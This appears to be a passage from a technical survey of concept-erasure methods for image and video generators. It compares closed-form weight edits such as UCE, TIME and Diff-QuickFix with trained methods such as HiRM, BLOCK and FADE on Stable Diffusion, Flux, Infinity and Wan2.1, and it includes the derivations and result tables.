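ROME uses gradient descent to find a memory value, running the rest of the language model and checking its output, so the search can compensate for much of what happens in later layers. Closed-form cross-attention edits copy their targets from another prompt, which takes almost no time but doesn't test whether the picture will change. TIME's tests showed that a copied target works only as well as the model responds to the prompt it came from.

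The two approaches can be compared fairly closely in the text encoder. Diff-QuickFix edits an early attention layer so that its output for the concept matches its output for a substitute prompt. HiRM, the method of *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), trains the encoder's first block so that the last layer's output for the concept resembles its output for a broader term, such as "painting" for "Van Gogh". Both were tested on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object. With Diff-QuickFix, the erased style was absent from 96.4% of the pictures and the erased object from 94.0%. With HiRM, both figures were 96.2%.

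Nudity has no obvious broader term to copy from, so HiRM builds a target by taking the encoder's output for a nude prompt and subtracting the average difference between prompts with and without nudity. On the I2P prompts, 17.8% of the pictures from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 contained nudity, compared with 2.0% after Diff-QuickFix and 0.7% after HiRM. The optimized target therefore seems to help mainly where no good prompt exists to copy. HiRM also changes more weights than Diff-QuickFix, which may explain some of the difference.

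MACE's last stage brings the two approaches together. If $W'$ is the refined matrix and $\Delta_i$ the adapter for concept $i$, the merged matrix minimizes

$$\sum_i\sum_j\|Wc_{ij}-(W'+\Delta_i)\,c_{ij}\|^2+\mu'\sum_j\|Wp_j-W_0p_j\|^2,$$

where the $c_{ij}$ are embeddings from prompts about concept $i$. Gradient descent has found the desired outputs, and least squares inserts them all at once. This is the division of labor in MEMIT. In the ablation, it protected the retained celebrities far better than averaging did, although more of the erased ones came back too.

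### Redirecting a word or removing an ability

A fact edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one. It hardly matters that GPT could still produce "Seattle" in other circumstances, as the masking experiments suggest it could. Erasure has a stricter aim, because the model's owner wants it to stop producing a kind of picture whatever the prompt. There is also no correct new answer that would show that the erasure had worked.

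An edit to $W_K$ and $W_V$ changes the keys and values computed from a word, but it leaves unchanged the weights of the convolutions, self-attention layers and decoder, which can still generate the concept. As *ACE* (2025) points out for image editing, a request need not name the concept, so other inputs can still lead an edited model to generate it.

Least squares can do slightly more than redirect a concept, depending on what the user preserves. Suppose the edit sends $c$ to the destination $c_*$, and $c_*$ is also in the preservation set. With a negligible ridge penalty, $W_1c=W_0c_*$ and $W_1c_*=W_0c_*$, so $W_1(c-c_*)=0$ and the edited matrix gives the same output for both concepts. In the notation $W_1=W_0A$, the matrix $A$ is singular, and if $c$ isn't a linear combination of the preserved embeddings, no input $x$ gives $Ax=c$. With TIME's ridge solution for a single pair, such an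 input nearly always exists.

The $2\times2$ example makes the difference concrete. Let $W_0$ be the identity, preserve $(1,0)$, and send $(1,1)$ to the output for $(1,0)$, with $\lambda=0.1$. The solution is

$$W_1\approx\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\-0.08&0.16\end{bmatrix}.$$

Recovering the old output $(1,1)$ would take an input of about $(1,\,6.7)$, far from both original vectors. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the required input grows without bound. But this blocks only one way of recovering the output, through one set of matrices.

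Some methods therefore also edit the weights that generate the image. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) pairs two closed-form edits. One changes the cross-attention projections so that every unwanted concept produces the output for the empty prompt's end marker, while preserving the outputs for tokens from neutral prompts, as UCE does. The other shrinks the self-attention projections to suppress the concept's remaining visual patterns. Self-attention operates on image features regardless of the prompt, so this edit can act even when the prompt doesn't reveal the concept. It is also harder to confine to the concept, because harmless images may use the same patterns.

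### Text that changes along with the image

The joint attention of Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux takes away the fixed text embeddings that the solve relied on. In the notation of *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing* (2025), with $t$ for text and $i$ for image, each attention step computes

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_t\oplus Q_i]\,[K_t\oplus K_i]^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)[V_t\oplus V_i],$$

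where $\oplus$ places one set of tokens after the other.

The memory key for a word now differs between layers and denoising steps, so an editing method has to use one version or average over many. A single matrix $A$ applied to the text embeddings can no longer replace the edits in all the layers, because each layer has its own inputs and an edit in one layer changes the inputs of the next. Words also compete with parts of the image in the softmax, so if the image attends less to a word, the attention may shift to other parts of the image, which can already contain the concept.

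*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* describes a second path by which text conditions Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. These models also compress the prompt into one pooled vector, which a small MLP processes. The result is combined with information about the noise level and adjusts the whole network. Editing $W_K$ and $W_V$ does not directly affect this path, so the study's method had to intervene there as well to suppress a concept reliably.

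The change of text encoder matters too. According to *EraseAnything++*, the words whose T5 features are closest to those of "nude" are "lean", "deer" and "girl". An editor who wants to protect the concepts most at risk therefore can't find them by looking for similar T5 vectors, though that might work with CLIP.

Infinity, the autoregressive generator that these studies test most, builds a picture as a series of token grids from coarse to fine, predicting each grid from the prompt and the coarser grids. But it encodes the prompt only once, with a T5 encoder, and every layer attends to the same fixed embeddings through ordinary cross-attention. Infinity is therefore closer to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the algebra of the solve than Stable Diffusion 3.5 is.

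### Tests on newer generators

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* compares UCE, LocoEdit and its own method, BLOCK, on four of these models. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, UCE and LocoEdit have to edit the key and value projections of the joint attention. UCE edits them in every layer, while LocoEdit edits them in only a few. UCE uses the empty token as its target.

BLOCK works at the point where text enters the image network, before the text begins to change. It replaces the layer there with a wider one, a *transcoder*, that imitates it while activating only 32 neurons per token. Each neuron $n$ adds its activation $z_n$ times an output vector $d_n$. To erase a concept, BLOCK pairs every neuron $n$ that the concept's token activates with a neuron $\pi(n)$ that the empty token activates, and sets

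$$d_n\leftarrow\frac{z^{\varnothing}_{\pi(n)}}{z_n}\,d_{\pi(n)}.$$

The outputs of the concept's neurons then add up to the output for the empty token. Like the MLP block as Geva and colleagues described it, the transcoder is a memory with one key and one value per neuron, but it is trained to keep concepts separate. Training takes 10 to 100 minutes per model, and each erasure after that takes about a second or less.

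A vision-language model, LLaVA, then named the object in each picture. These are the percentages of pictures in which it recognized the object in the prompt:

| Model | Unedited | Erased object: UCE | LocoEdit | BLOCK | Other objects: UCE | LocoEdit | BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 94.3 | 15.6 | 62.1 | 32.0 | 82.2 | 85.8 | 93.0 |
| Flux | 95.3 | 12.6 | 64.3 | 6.8 | 82.3 | 91.2 | 96.6 |
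| Infinity-2B | 95.6 | 27.5 | 14.3 | 8.8 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 84.5 |
| Infinity-8B | 96.4 | 24.7 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 69.4 | 70.5 | 95.7 |

UCE did better on the joint-attention models than their architecture would suggest. It removed most of the target objects, while scores on other objects fell by 12 to 13 points. On both versions of Infinity, where the text embeddings are fixed, those scores fell by 26 to 27 points, possibly because each grid depends on the coarser ones, so an early error becomes part of the input to every later grid. LocoEdit was weak on the joint-attention models and much stronger on Infinity. The difference in architecture could explain this, but so could the choice of layers, which the study had to make differently for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.

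UCE and LocoEdit apparently had no effect on styles in Flux. The study reports that 67.4% of Flux's pictures no longer showed the erased style after UCE, but the unedited model would score about 68%, because LLaVA recognized the requested style in only 31.8% of its pictures. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, recognition of the erased style did fall, from 62.1% to 38.2% with UCE and to 58.5% with LocoEdit.

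When the researchers erased ten objects one after another, a combined score for erasure and retention fell by more than 30 points for LocoEdit on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Infinity-8B, and by 15 to 20 points for both weight edits on Flux. BLOCK's score stayed above 70%, and it gives the same result whether it erases concepts one at a time or together.

Other studies report much weaker results for the same closed-form edits. The HiRM study found that UCE lowered the share of I2P pictures with nudity on Flux only from 4.5% to 3.3%. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE had lowered the share from 17.8% to 0.9%. Diff-QuickFix barely changed the share on Flux, leaving it at 4.4%. The BLOCK study also ran UCE on Flux with the I2P prompts and counted 173 detections instead of 605, a drop of 71%.

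The two groups probably applied edits of different strength. In the HiRM study, the score for how well ordinary pictures match their captions barely changed, from 0.308 to 0.309. In the BLOCK study, the Fréchet Inception Distance rose from 21.3 to 30.7, the largest increase of any method tested. Joint attention doesn't seem to make a closed-form edit impossible, but a strong effect came with visible damage. Moving the edit upstream avoids some of this damage. BLOCK does this, as did Zhang and colleagues when they applied their null-space edit to the embedding layers of Flux's text encoders.

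The disagreement is even larger for Infinity-2B. In *Closing the Safety Gap*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier still recognized 92.8% of erased objects after UCE, compared with 94.2% before, whereas the BLOCK study's figure after UCE is 27.5%. Recognition of erased styles fell only from 76.0% to 68.2%. However, Zhong and colleagues ran all the older methods inside their own training framework and state that only the loss function differed between them. They may therefore have minimized UCE's objective by training instead of using the closed-form solution. They also tested with prompts of varying length written by a language model, and longer prompts give the encoder more tokens that can hold copies of a concept.

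Zhong and colleagues designed their framework for the way Infinity builds pictures, grid by grid from coarse to fine. Methods such as ESD train an edited model to match the original one at each denoising step. Doing the same at each of Infinity's grids let small errors build up until the pictures collapsed. The framework prevents this by giving the edited model, during training, the coarse grids that the original model produces for a harmless version of the prompt. The complete method reduced recognition of erased objects to 4.4% and lowered recognition of other objects only from 76.0% to 75.7%.

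A fixed change to $W_K$ and $W_V$ applies at every grid and every position, which may be far more than necessary. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored each combination of layer, grid and position by how much it reads from a concept's tokens. The score is the length of the attention-weighted sum of those tokens' value vectors, so it reflects both the attention weights and the values. The high scores clustered at certain coarse grids and a few positions. On Infinity-8B, giving only the top 5% a neutral prompt cut nudity detections from 211 to 55, but raised the Fréchet Inception Distance from 29.3 to 52.4. Fine-tuning restricted to the same places left 75 detections and a distance of 29.9. Their adaptation of MACE to the model, which also used fine-tuning, left 103 detections.

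The video generator Wan2.1 has ordinary cross-attention, which makes it a useful check on how much depends on joint attention. In *FADE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) used a solve based on UCE's to erase 16 concepts from it. Wan2.1 passes the text embeddings through a small nonlinear network before they reach $W_K$ and $W_V$, so they took the memory keys after that network, as ROME takes its key after the nonlinearity in the MLP block. They also averaged each key over the bare concept and four phrases describing movement, such as "parachute drifting", much as ROME averages over random prefixes. Even so, the solve alone left the concepts largely visible.

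Although the same edited matrix applies to every frame of a video, an erased concept can be absent from most of a clip and reappear for a few frames. An average over frames can hide this, so Li and colleagues also report the highest recognition score of any frame. They trained adapters whose strength varies with the frame and the denoising step, with an extra penalty on the frames where the concept showed most. On nine kinds of object, the full method reduced average recognition from 77.8% to 4.9%. Removing the dependence on the frame hardly changed that average, but it tripled the gap between the average and the highest-scoring frame.
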